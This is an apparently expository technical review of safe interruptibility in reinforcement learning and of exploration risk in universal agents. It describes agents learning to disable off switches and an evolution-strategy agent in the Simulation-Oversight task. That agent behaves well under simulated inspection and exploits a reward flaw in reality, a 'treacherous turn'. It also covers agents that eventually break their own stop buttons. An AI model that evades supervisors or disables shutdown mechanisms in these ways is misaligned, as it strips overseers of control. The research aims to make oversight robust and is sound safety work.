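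Safe Sarsa does not fit the on-policy/off-policy distinction well, because it is on-policy with respect to the base policy and off-policy with respect to the policy the agent executes. Langlois and Everitt argue that the distinction doesn't predict how an algorithm responds to interruptions. They look instead at the algorithm's objective, meaning the equations that its final policy and values satisfy.

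### Overrides that can depend on the policy

Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP), adds an action selection function to an ordinary MDP. This function, P_A(a | π, s), gives the probability that action a reaches the environment in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without overrides, it equals π(a | s). Under the 2016 definition of interruptions, it equals the interruptible policy INT^θ(π)(a | s).

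Langlois and Everitt call the base policy π the virtual policy and the executed policy P_A(· | π, s) the empirical policy.

Because P_A depends on the whole policy, the override in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. The model can therefore describe a supervisor who first runs the policy in a simulator, or who reads a neural network's activations and lets the agent proceed only if they look acceptable. It also covers unwanted changes, such as a damaged motor. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to drones that see only part of their surroundings and that a pilot or safety system can briefly take over.

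An agent can escape an override in two ways. It can move towards states where the supervisor interferes less, as the warehouse robot does by staying indoors. Langlois and Everitt call this tendency an adversarial state incentive. It can also change its policy so that the supervisor doesn't step in at all, for example by behaving well whenever it is in the simulator. They call this an adversarial policy incentive. The second way doesn't work against the interruptions defined in the 2016 paper, because I and θ do not depend on the base policy.

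### Four objectives that overrides pull apart

In an ordinary MDP, all four of the following objectives lead to an optimal policy. With overrides, they can lead to different ones.

Reward maximisation means choosing the policy with the highest expected reward when the overrides are in place. Evolution strategies do this directly by testing variations of a whole policy and moving towards those that earn the most reward. Proposition 1, which is true by definition, states that reward maximisation produces the best policy for the task with overrides. This objective allows both incentives.

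The objective of Q-learning is Bellman optimality, which requires the table to equal Q*, the fixed point of the operator H, and the policy to pick the action with the highest entry in each state. P_A does not appear in H, so by Proposition 2 the solution is an optimal policy for the task without overrides. The one-line proof covers every possible override, including those that depend on the policy.

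The remaining two objectives are for the two versions of Sarsa, whose targets use the table entry for a next action a′. In both, the policy must also be greedy with respect to its own table. In the virtual version, a′ comes from the base policy, as in Safe Sarsa. P_A again drops out, and by Proposition 3 the solution is an optimal policy for the task without overrides. In the empirical version, a′ is the executed action, drawn from P_A. By Proposition 4, the entry for a is then the true value of executing a now and continuing under the overrides.

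However, the action an agent chooses may differ from the one it executes. The empirical version ranks actions as if the supervisor will not override the current choice, but it accounts for overrides at every later step. It therefore allows the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

| Objective | Typical algorithm | Accounts for an override of the present action? | Accounts for later overrides? |
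|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Safe (virtual) Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Ordinary (empirical) Sarsa | No | Yes |

With interruptions as defined in 2016, the first and last rows give the same behaviour. In the two-state example, both lead to action b in s1 once θ is above 0.3, while the other two rows lead to a. The agent can avoid states where interruptions happen, but within a state its policy doesn't affect the chance that the operator takes over, so the best action to choose is also the best one to execute. Reward maximisation and the empirical objective differ only when the supervisor reacts to the policy.

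Langlois and Everitt count virtual Sarsa, empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies as on-policy methods. In the table, these three methods each respond differently, and virtual Sarsa responds the same way as off-policy Q-learning.

An off-policy agent can also fail to be safely interruptible. Suppose an agent collects data by acting at random, but updates its table by averaging the next state's entries over the interruptible policy, as one version of Expected Sarsa does. It is off-policy because it learns about a policy it isn't following, but its table converges to the values under interruption, so it prefers to avoid s2.

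### Do the algorithms reach these solutions?

Langlois and Everitt also prove that the algorithms reach their objectives. Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the task without overrides if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often (Theorem 6). Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if it meets this condition and its base policy becomes greedy (Theorem 7).

The exploration condition is harder to meet in Langlois and Everitt's model than in the 2016 model. An override can permanently block an action, and then no amount of randomness in the base policy will get that action explored. Langlois and Everitt point out that no general rule for choosing policies guarantees enough exploration in their model.

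Their Theorem 8, on empirical Sarsa, applies only if the empirical equations have a solution. An appendix gives an example with no solution. It has a single state, in which action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and returns to the same state, with γ = 0.9. The supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy chooses action 3 with certainty.

- If the policy always picks action 1, action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so the policy should switch to action 3.
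- If it mixes the two, action 3 is worth between 2.8 and 10, so the policy should pick it every time.
- If it always picks action 3, the supervisor forces action 2 at the next step. Action 3 is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so the policy should switch to action 1.

No policy is greedy with respect to its own values. (The printed proof names action 2 as the best choice in the last case, which is a slip, but the conclusion holds.)

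A Sarsa agent that explores would not run into this problem while it learns. It never picks action 3 with certainty, so the supervisor never steps in, and the entry for action 3 approaches 10 as exploration fades. The override starts only when someone turns exploration off. The problem would appear earlier if the probability that the supervisor replaced action 3 equaled the policy's probability of choosing it. Updates would then raise the entry whenever it was below 2 and lower it whenever it was above 2, so it would hover around 2 while the agent kept switching between actions 1 and 3.

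The equations can also have two solutions. Suppose a robot starts each episode by choosing between bay X, where sorting a crate earns a reward of 1, and bay Y, where it earns 0.5. In bay X, the supervisor inspects the policy and stops the robot with a probability equal to the policy's chance of choosing Y. The robot earns 0 if it is stopped.

With γ = 0.9, X is worth 0.9 and Y is worth 0.45 under a policy that picks X, so the robot keeps picking X. Under a policy that picks Y, the robot learns from its rare visits to X that the supervisor stops it there. X is then worth 0, so the robot keeps picking Y. Early experience can decide which solution the robot reaches.

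Theorem 8 wrongly rules out this second solution because it relies on a general theorem that overstates when there is a single limit. The 2016 interruptions avoid both problems because the operator's response doesn't depend on the policy, so Lemma 16 guarantees exactly one solution.

### What the algorithms learned in practice

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions on a small task they call Simulation-Oversight, which separates the objectives more clearly than an off switch does. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but has a 10% chance of ending up in the other one. It then completes the task properly, exploits a flaw in the reward function, or aborts.

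Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality, and aborting always earns -3. When the agent reaches reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real agent to abort.

They trained each algorithm 100 times for 10 million steps. For each algorithm, all 100 runs ended in the same policy, which chose the actions in the table below with probability above 99%. The last column follows from the rules of the task.

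| Policy | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| What the supervisor wants | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa found the best policy for a world without a supervisor, and the supervisor caught them every time they ran in the real environment. Because of how the program broke ties, these two and empirical Sarsa started with the policy the supervisor wants, and learning then lowered their reward.

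Empirical Sarsa avoided reality because it took the supervisor into account when choosing where to work. Its entries for the simulation compare only 1 with 0 and don't reflect that completing the task there would have changed the supervisor's response in reality.

The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more data, but it learned to behave well in simulation and to exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", a term for an agent that cooperates until it can safely stop. They consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because the supervisor can see from their behaviour that the reward function is wrong. This holds only while the supervisor is there, since without one these agents exploit the flaw openly.

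The other two tasks come from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In the off-switch task, the agent walks through a warehouse corridor to a goal worth 50, losing 1 per step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends, and episodes last at most 100 steps. A longer route passes a button that disables this interruption. The agent is meant to leave the button alone.

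In the whisky task, the agent can pick up a flask worth 5 on its way to gold worth 50. After drinking the whisky, it moves at random 90% of the time, so in this task it should account for the change to its actions and avoid the flask.

Langlois and Everitt rebuilt both tasks with small changes. Their whisky grid is only 4 by 2 cells. Random steps do little harm on such a small grid, so they biased the drunken moves away from the gold. Their main text reports 15 runs per algorithm and 100 million training steps, while an appendix reports 10 runs of 10 million steps.

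| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each algorithm gets one task right and the other wrong. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions leaves the off switch alone, but for the same reason it fails to learn that whisky makes it stagger. A safely interruptible algorithm therefore fails to learn about some kinds of damage it does to itself.

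The off-switch result for virtual Sarsa is less clear than it looks in the table. The average probability of disabling the switch rose at the end of training, and individual runs alternated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate of 0.1, which they used because with a shrinking rate the agent was extremely slow to learn how much reward a permanent interruption loses. The convergence theorem requires a shrinking rate, so the experiment neither contradicts nor confirms it.

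A detail in *AI Safety Gridworlds* supports their view of the labels. Its experiments used Rainbow, a neural-network descendant of Q-learning that normally uses multi-step targets. With three-step targets, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so the experimenters reduced the target to one step. The longer target includes the results of actions the agent took, and this changes what an algorithm from the Q-learning family learns.

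Langlois and Everitt conclude that the objective an algorithm satisfies in the limit determines how it responds to overrides. They add that many learning algorithms assume the chosen action is the one executed, and that designers can use this assumption to keep an agent blind to parts of its environment, which makes it easier to control.

### Policy-gradient methods

None of these theorems covers policy search, which adjusts the parameters of a policy directly instead of reading the policy off a table of values. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure at the end of their paper whether such algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradient among the algorithms that are not safely interruptible. It gives no proof, but a short derivation supports the claim.

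Let w be the parameters of the base policy π_w, and let J(w) be the expected reward of INT^θ(π_w), interruptions included. The probability of a whole episode is a product with one group of factors per step. The environment's transition probabilities do not depend on w. On a step where the operator takes over, the action contributes θ · I · π^INT(a | s), which doesn't depend on w either. On any other step it contributes (1 − θ · I) · π_w(a | s). Taking the logarithm and differentiating removes everything except the agent's own choices:

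∇J(w) = E[ G · Σ ∇ log π_w(a_t | s_t) ], summing only over steps without an interruption

Here G is the discounted reward of the whole episode, including the rewards earned during interruptions. A method that follows this gradient therefore increases the value of the interruptible policy. At best it reaches the int-optimal policy, which is not safely interruptible in general.

In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) prove the same formula for walking robots with a recovery controller that takes over in a fixed set of states. Random interruptions fit their theorem if the state includes the outcome of the random draw that decides whether the interruption takes effect.

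The two-state example shows where the climb ends. Let p be the probability that the base policy takes a in s1, and suppose it always takes a in s2 when nobody interrupts it. Solving the equations for the two states gives

V1 = (0.9 + (0.6 − 0.5θ) · p) / (0.5 + 0.25p)

and the slope of V1 with respect to p is

(0.075 − 0.25θ) / (0.5 + 0.25p)²

The slope is positive when θ is below 0.3 and negative when θ is above 0.3, whatever the value of p. Above 0.3, an agent that follows the exact gradient therefore lowers p towards zero from any starting point between 0 and 1. At θ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, for example, the slope is −0.38. If θ_t tends to 1, the base policy ends up always taking b, with the same shortfall of 0.2 as Sarsa. In larger tasks, gradient ascent can also stop early at a local peak, but that does not protect against learning to avoid interruptions.

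### Whose action gets the credit?

The formula leaves out the interrupted steps, and a programmer who wraps an interruption mechanism around an existing policy-gradient agent may forget to do so. Suppose that θ is 0.9, the base policy picks a or b in s2 with equal probability, and the average return from there is 1.75 after a and 0.75 after b. The agent executes b on 95% of its visits. If the update credits it with all of those choices, the average push on its preference for a is

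0.05 × 0.5 × 1.75 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.31

Because the operator keeps forcing the other action and the returns are positive, the agent learns to imitate the operator and becomes less likely to pick the better action. Subtracting the average return of 0.8 from every return, a common way to reduce noise, makes the update favor the better action in this example, but the update is then nearly twice as large as it should be.

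Daneshmand and colleagues tested the difference on simulated robots, running each method ten times. On Ant, a four-legged robot whose recovery controller let it fall in 8.7% of interventions, their full method reached the target reward in all ten runs. A version that kept the recovery steps reached it in two.

Leaving out the operator's actions is enough only if the operator ignores the policy. If P_A depends on π, the override probabilities also depend on w, and the derivation above misses a term. Langlois and Everitt tested one such case, a choice among three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The override favours actions that the policy makes unlikely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the first action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action, so that the override would pick the best one, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE, the original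 policy-gradient algorithm, split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and earned −0.54, less than the 0 a uniformly random policy would have earned. Langlois and Everitt left a precise explanation of its behaviour to future work.

### Can policy-gradient methods be made safe?

Daneshmand and colleagues want almost the opposite of safe interruptibility. Their recovery controller stays active after training, so they want the robot to learn the best policy given that the controller will step in. They also show that the reward with interventions differs from the reward the policy would earn alone by at most 2 · r_max · β / (1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the discounted share of time that the policy, acting alone, would spend in the states where the controller takes over.

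In the two-state example with θ = 1, a policy that always takes b in s1 has β = 0 and no gap, while one that always takes a has β = 1/3 and a gap of 0.67. A policy can therefore eliminate the gap by avoiding states where anyone would intervene. This behaviour is good for a robot that should not fall over, but Orseau and Armstrong want to prevent it.

One could instead climb the uninterrupted value by weighting each episode according to how much more likely it would have been without interruptions. This works in principle as long as θ stays below 1, but the weights become extreme. Suppose the base policy always takes a in s2 and θ is 0.99. An episode with three visits to s2 then counts only if all three interruptions fail. This happens once in a million times, and the episode gets a weight of a million. In the experiments of Daneshmand and colleagues, reweighting made the gradient estimate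 noisier than leaving out the recovery steps, with a variance up to 13 orders of magnitude larger.

A more promising approach is to apply the repair that works for Sarsa. An actor-critic method learns a table of Q-values, the critic, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values. In the two-state example, if the critic's target uses the executed next action, the advantage of a over b in s1 is 0.6 − 0.5θ − 0.25 · V1, where V1 includes interruptions. At θ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, this is −0.24, so the policy moves towards b.

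If the critic instead draws the next action from the base policy, as Safe Sarsa does, the advantage of a is 0.6 − 0.25 · V1, where V1 is now the value without interruptions. V1 is between 1.8 and 2, so the advantage is between 0.10 and 0.15 for every θ, and the policy moves towards a.

Both versions would normally count as on-policy, and they differ only in which next action the critic uses. By Proposition 3, a greedy policy that agrees with the second critic's table is optimal for the task without overrides. Neither Orseau and Armstrong nor Langlois and Everitt prove that a method of this kind converges when the critic and the policy change at the same time.

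## Can an agent that learns any computable environment be safely interruptible?

The theorems on Q-learning and Sarsa assume an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, where the agent can recover from any mistake. Orseau and Armstrong also wanted a result without these assumptions, partly to answer the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Their counterexample is an idealised universal agent, which no computer could run but which learns to do well in any deterministic environment a program could generate. Their Theorem 18 shows that such an agent can be weakly safely interruptible.

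### Why AIXI is unsuitable

The best-known universal agent is AIXI, defined by Marcus Hutter. It assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and takes the action with the highest expected reward over the environments that remain possible. It explores only when it expects to gain more reward by exploring than it gives up.

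Without interruptions, safe interruptibility reduces to asymptotic optimality, so an agent that isn't asymptotically optimal can't be safely interruptible. AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments, so it isn't even weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Orseau proved this, refuting an earlier conjecture by Hutter.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show how this happens with a simpler Bayesian agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Action 0 always earns 0.5. Action 1 earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the switch never happening, 1/4 to it having happened at the start, and the remaining 1/4 across later steps. With γ = 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever is worth 1, trying action 1 on the first step is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875.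 This is more than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent explores early on.

Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and earns nothing. The probability that the switch never comes is now 102/103, and another try is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103 = 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the switch comes at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could from then on.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, note that this problem can arise even when a Bayesian agent has only finitely many deterministic environments to tell apart and gives each a positive prior. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, recall an earlier result that a sufficiently bad prior can make a Bayesian agent stick to any policy that yields some reward.

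### Lattimore and Hutter's agent

Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which Orseau and Armstrong call π^L, uses a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step, it finds the first environment on the list that agrees with everything it has seen so far and acts optimally for that environment. It also explores in bursts, which start at step t with probability 1/t and consist of about log t steps of random actions.

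The bursts have to get longer because some rewards appear only after a long sequence of unpromising actions. Suppose a warehouse robot can sort boxes for 0.5 per step or pull a lever that earns nothing until the fifth pull in a row. The fifth pull opens a storeroom, and that pull and every later step earn 1. With γ = 0.9, sorting forever is worth 5, while pulling the lever five times is worth 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56. The robot's list has an earlier, simpler model in which the lever never does anything. That model fits everything the robot sees until it pulls the lever five times in a row, so outside its bursts the robot sorts boxes and loses 1.56 in value.

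The original agent is weakly optimal with probability 1 when the discount factor is constant. Orseau and Armstrong changed two things to make it interruptible.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" makes exploration bursts more frequent, starting one at step t with probability √(t+1) − √t, or about 1/(2√t). To expose a wrong model, a burst may have to run for k steps without an interruption. If people are always trying to interrupt, this happens with probability (1 − θ)ᵏ, where θ is the probability that the agent complies with an attempt. Suppose bursts start with probability 1/t and 1 − θ is 1/log t. The probability of an uninterrupted burst is then 1/(t · (log t)ᵏ), and for k of 2 or more these probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma such bursts eventually stop. With 1 − θ = 1/log log t the sum is infinite, but compliance rises extremely slowly. The new burst probability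 keeps the sum infinite even when 1 − θ is 1/log t, so compliance can rise faster.

| Step | Original agent: θ | Original agent: bursts so far | Modified agent: θ | Modified agent: bursts so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 7 | 0.86 | 31 |
| 1 million | 0.62 | 14 | 0.93 | 999 |
| 1 billion | 0.67 | 21 | 0.95 | 31,622 |

At step one million, a burst of extra exploration lasts about 14 steps and begins about once every 2,000 steps, so the modified agent spends only about 0.7% of its time exploring.

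The other change is that the agent may switch to a different model only after a burst. If its current model makes a wrong prediction between bursts, it keeps acting on that model until the next burst, which at step one million would be 2,000 steps away on average. This is strange behavior, but the restriction simplifies one of the proofs, and Orseau and Armstrong expect that the theorem would hold without it.

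### Splitting the shortfall in two

Theorem 18 states that π^L is weakly safely interruptible in the class of all deterministic computable environments, with θ_t = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). The formula is negative at t = 1, so θ_1 has to be set to 0. The same sequence works for every initiation function and every interruption policy.

The proof starts from the fact that evidence can only move the agent down the list, and never past the true environment μ, because no observation can contradict μ. So the agent changes its model finitely many times and then permanently keeps a final model μ̄, whose optimal policy is π̄. The final model need not be the true one. In the warehouse, it could be the model with the useless lever, if the robot never pulls the lever five times in a row.

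Write INT for the interrupted agent that generates the history. At each step i, the shortfall of the base policy splits into two parts:

V_i(INT, π^μ) − V_i(INT, π^L) = [V_i(INT, π^μ) − V_i(INT, π̄)] + [V_i(INT, π̄) − V_i(INT, π^L)]

The first bracket is what the agent would lose by always acting on its final model instead of the truth. The second is the difference between always acting on that model and acting as the agent really does, bursts included. The proof must show that the time average of each bracket goes to zero.

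### Exposing a wrong model

If rewards are between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards from k steps ahead onwards add at most γᵏ/(1 − γ) to a policy's value. The Approximation Lemma (Lemma 20) uses this bound to compare two deterministic policies, each in its own deterministic environment. If both policy-environment pairs produce the same history for the next k steps, and k is large enough that γᵏ/(1 − γ) ≤ ε, their values differ by at most ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.75, the smallest such k is 25.

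Turned around, the lemma says that a difference in value must show up as a difference in what the agent observes, and soon. The Separation Lemma (Lemma 22) applies this to a wrong model ν that fits the history so far. Suppose that acting on ν loses more than ε compared with acting optimally. Then following either the best policy for ν or the best policy for μ will contradict ν within k steps, where k is now the horizon for ε/2. There are two cases:

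- If ν overrates its own best policy by more than ε/2, following that policy soon brings a disappointment that ν didn't predict.
- Otherwise, ν is roughly right about its own best policy. The truly best policy is worth over ε more than that in reality. But ν can't rate it above its own favourite, so ν underrates it by more than ε/2, and following it soon brings a surprise.

The useless-lever model is an example of the second case because it is right about sorting but wrong about pulling the lever. For ε = 1.5, the lemma guarantees a contradiction within 25 steps, though five pulls are enough to produce one.

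Lattimore and Hutter's version of this lemma was slightly wrong, because it claimed that following the truly best policy is always enough to contradict a wrong environment ν. Suppose ν is right about sorting but predicts a reward of 1 for each pull of a lever that really earns nothing. The best policy is to sort, which never contradicts ν, so the agent has to pull the lever once to discover the error. Orseau and Armstrong mention in a footnote that their version fixes a minor mistake.

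Lemma 24 then shows by contradiction that the first bracket averages out to zero. Suppose it doesn't. Then for some ε > 0, there is a fixed share of steps, at infinitely many points in time, at which acting on μ̄ loses more than ε. (This follows from Lemma 23, which says that an average can't stay high if only a tiny share of the terms are high.) At each of these steps, μ̄ is one lucky burst away from being contradicted. The burst has to start at that step, run for k steps without an interruption, and happen to pick the actions of the policy that exposes the model. With m available actions, the probability of all this is at least about

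1/(2√t) · (1/log t)ᵏ · (1/m)ᵏ

Orseau and Armstrong write 1/√t for the first factor, which is twice the correct value, but the constant doesn't affect the argument. For any fixed k, (log t)ᵏ eventually stays below t^(1/4), so the probability is eventually above a constant times 1/t^(3/4). The sum of these probabilities over a fixed share of the steps therefore grows without limit, at least as fast as t^(1/4). By the extended Borel-Cantelli lemma, such bursts occur infinitely often. But a single burst contradicts μ̄, which the agent never abandons, so the assumption was false.

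Without interruptions, the warehouse robot takes about 2,000 steps to open the storeroom. It takes far longer if people try to interrupt it at every step and make it sort. At step one million, the chance that a burst begins and opens the storeroom with its first five actions is about 3 in 100 billion. The expected number of such bursts reaches one after roughly 10¹⁹ steps. Counting bursts in which the run of five pulls comes later reduces this to something like 10¹⁵ steps.

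### Following the model most of the time

The second bracket compares π̄ with the agent's own base policy, which follows π̄ except during bursts. If we imagine that all the random draws for exploration are made in advance, the two policies behave identically until the next burst. When that burst is at least n steps away, the Approximation Lemma bounds the difference between their values by γⁿ/(1 − γ). In Lemma 21, Orseau and Armstrong let n grow slowly, as (t+1)^(1/8), so that this difference vanishes.

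This step needs the rule that the agent switches models only after a burst. The bracket concerns a future without interruptions, which the agent never experiences. In that future, following π̄ might contradict μ̄, even though the interrupted history never does. Without the rule, the agent would then switch to another model and stop following π̄.

A step counts as spoiled if it falls in a burst or fewer than n steps before one. Each burst spoils at most n + log t steps, and by step t the agent has started about √t bursts on average. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most about (n + log t) · √t. By Markov's inequality, for large t, the chance that at least (t+1)^(3/4) steps are spoiled is at most about 2(t+1)^(−1/8). At step 10¹², there is at least a 93% chance that fewer than one step in a thousand is spoiled.

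### A missing step in Lemma 21

Orseau and Armstrong conclude from this bound that the average difference goes to zero with probability 1, but the bound doesn't imply this. It shows that a large average difference is unlikely at any particular late time, but the average difference could still be large at infinitely many times. The Borel-Cantelli lemma doesn't rule this out, because the bounds 2(t+1)^(−1/8) have an infinite sum. Weak optimality requires convergence with probability 1, so the proof has a gap.

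Checking the average only at steps 1, 2¹⁶, 3¹⁶ and so on closes the gap. At step n¹⁶, the chance of too many spoiled steps is about 2/n², and these chances add up to about 3.3. Because this sum is finite, the Borel-Cantelli lemma implies that with probability 1 only finitely many checks fail. At every check after the last failure, fewer than about n¹² of the first n¹⁶ steps are spoiled.

The spoiled share also stays small between checks, because the number of spoiled steps never decreases. At any time between n¹⁶ and (n+1)¹⁶, that number is below about (n+1)¹² and at least n¹⁶ steps have passed, so the share is at most about (n+1)¹²/n¹⁶, which goes to zero. On the remaining steps the two policies have almost the same value, so the second bracket averages to zero with probability 1 and Theorem 18 still holds.

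Lattimore and Hutter included a step of this kind in their original proof, checking at times 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The 2016 version seems to have lost it when the burst probability changed.

### Why the guarantee is only weak

π^L can't be strongly optimal because its bursts get longer. Take a warehouse where the lever really is useless. When a burst of 14 steps starts, the robot is about to waste half of those steps on the lever, which costs about 1.9 of the 5 that sorting is worth. Later bursts cost more, up to 2.5. They become rarer, so the average shortfall goes to zero, but the shortfall itself keeps coming back.

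Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem suggests that no universal agent could do better. In their first environment, "up" earns 0.5 and "down" earns 0. After some time T, a strongly optimal policy must never choose "down" many times in a row, or its value would keep dropping. Their second environment is the same, except that choosing "down" enough times in a row after time T unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The policy never does this, so it loses at least a quarter of the highest possible value.

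However, a randomised policy need not have such a time T, because it can keep exploring with ever smaller probability. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* to build a strongly optimal agent called Inq. So the impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a strongly safely interruptible universal agent that randomises.

The theorem has other limits:

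- **Nobody can build π^L.** No program can reliably find the first computable environment that fits a history. This isn't just a weakness of one design. For any computable policy, there is a computable environment that pays 1 for every action except the one the policy would choose. Lattimore and Hutter showed this for deterministic policies, and Cohen and colleagues say that a simple modification extends it to randomised ones. With a smaller set of environments that a program can list and simulate, a computer with a source of random numbers could run the agent.
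- **The environment must be deterministic.** π^L discards a model after one wrong prediction. In a noisy world, a wrong prediction proves little.
- **The discount factor must be constant.** With discount weights of 1/(k(k+1)) for step k, an agent at step t places half of its weight on the next t steps. To find everything it cares about, it would need bursts as long as its whole life so far. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal with these weights.

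### Thompson sampling and Inq

Are other agents that are asymptotically optimal in noisy environments also safely interruptible? One such agent is BayesExp, which explores whenever it expects to learn enough from doing so. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists it as weakly optimal.

Another is Thompson sampling, which Leike, Orseau and colleagues studied in the same year as the interruptibility paper. The agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment until the rewards beyond that point hardly matter, and then draws again. They proved that its expected shortfall goes to zero in any countable class of environments that contains the true one. They also gave an example, developed with Armstrong, in which it isn't strongly optimal. The agent keeps drawing models that predict a reward at the end of a path, and each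 time it follows the path and finds nothing. They left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues describe it that way.

Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its prior has finite uncertainty, so the total it can expect to learn is finite, and its probability of exploring goes to zero. In the limit, it correctly predicts the consequences of every course of action over any fixed number of steps. This makes it strongly optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, provided its horizon doesn't keep growing.

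Neither paper proves anything about interruptions. The agent's beliefs shouldn't be a problem, for the same reason that Q-learning's updates aren't. Interruptions are again a problem because they cut exploration short. For Thompson sampling, an argument like the one for Lemma 24 looks possible, since uninterrupted stretches would still recur if θ rose slowly enough.

Inq's strong guarantee looks harder to keep. The proof relies on the agent having a reasonable chance of finishing any m-step exploration that still promises information. When the agent is always interrupted, that chance is multiplied by (1 − θ)ᵐ, which goes to zero. Because the supply of information is finite, the argument then shows only that the steps at which Inq still has much to learn become a vanishing share of the total, and such steps might never stop occurring. That would be enough for something like weak safe interruptibility,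 but not obviously for the strong version.

### Exploring until something breaks

Asymptotic optimality, the condition that excludes AIXI, creates a more basic problem for all of these agents because it forces them to keep taking risks. Leike and colleagues warned that such an agent "has to explore all the traps because they might contain hidden treasure". Cohen and colleagues formalized this warning as a theorem in a 2020 paper.

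Suppose an agent tries some course of action ten times and then never again, though it keeps having the chance. Another computable environment is identical except that the eleventh try brings the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart, because it never makes the eleventh try. In the second environment, it keeps missing the maximum reward, so it isn't strongly optimal. To be strongly optimal, an agent must therefore try a course of action infinitely often if it keeps having the chance. If a course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each try, the probability of surviving 1,000 tries is about 0.004%, and the probability of surviving infinitely many is zero.

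The theorem applies to any event. With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent will either cause the event or permanently lose any real opportunity to cause it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. For a weakly optimal agent, the opportunities may continue, but not at a steady share of steps. The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent in an environment that did could safely stop exploring. The conclusion holds for all existing asymptotically optimal agents even without that assumption.

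This applies to π^L when nobody interrupts it. π^L is weakly optimal only in deterministic environments, but the altered environment in the argument is deterministic whenever the true one is. Interruptions don't prevent the outcome either. By the calculation in Lemma 24, if a situation comes up at a steady share of steps, uninterrupted bursts of any given length keep occurring there, and they eventually include every possible sequence of actions.

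Suppose the robot is standing at a cliff edge, one of its two actions is to step off, and people always try to pull it back. At step one million, its chance of stepping off is about 1 in 4,000. That is the probability that it is exploring (0.7%), times the probability that the interruption fails (7%), times the probability that it picks stepping off from the two actions (one half).

The event could also be the agent breaking its stop button. Theorem 18 guarantees that π^L learns no lasting preference for avoiding interruptions. Yet if the button stays within reach, π^L will eventually break it at random. π^L can still meet the definition of safe interruptibility when this happens, as does the robot that disables its button on the first step.

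### Replies to the objection

One reply is that "sooner or later" may be very late. Stepping off a cliff takes a single action, so it happens quickly. As the storeroom example shows, a precise sequence of five actions could take longer to happen than any real robot will last if people keep trying to interrupt. Designers could therefore put the button behind a complicated enough sequence of actions. This protects against accidents, but not against an agent with a reason to reach the button.

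Incapacitation may also be less serious than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues point out that a chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated in any ordinary sense. The same could be said of a warehouse robot behind a fence. They are concerned with advanced agents in the real world, where an agent unable to do anything dangerous could do very little.

Cohen and colleagues respond by giving up asymptotic optimality. They argue that AIXI behaves reasonably when it stops exploring because exploration isn't worth the risk. They propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself but sometimes hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert, and learns from what happens. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the probability of handing over goes to zero, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor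 would from the same position.

They tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where any cell could hold a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed its mentor as well as Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee gave the mentor control on about 7% of steps.

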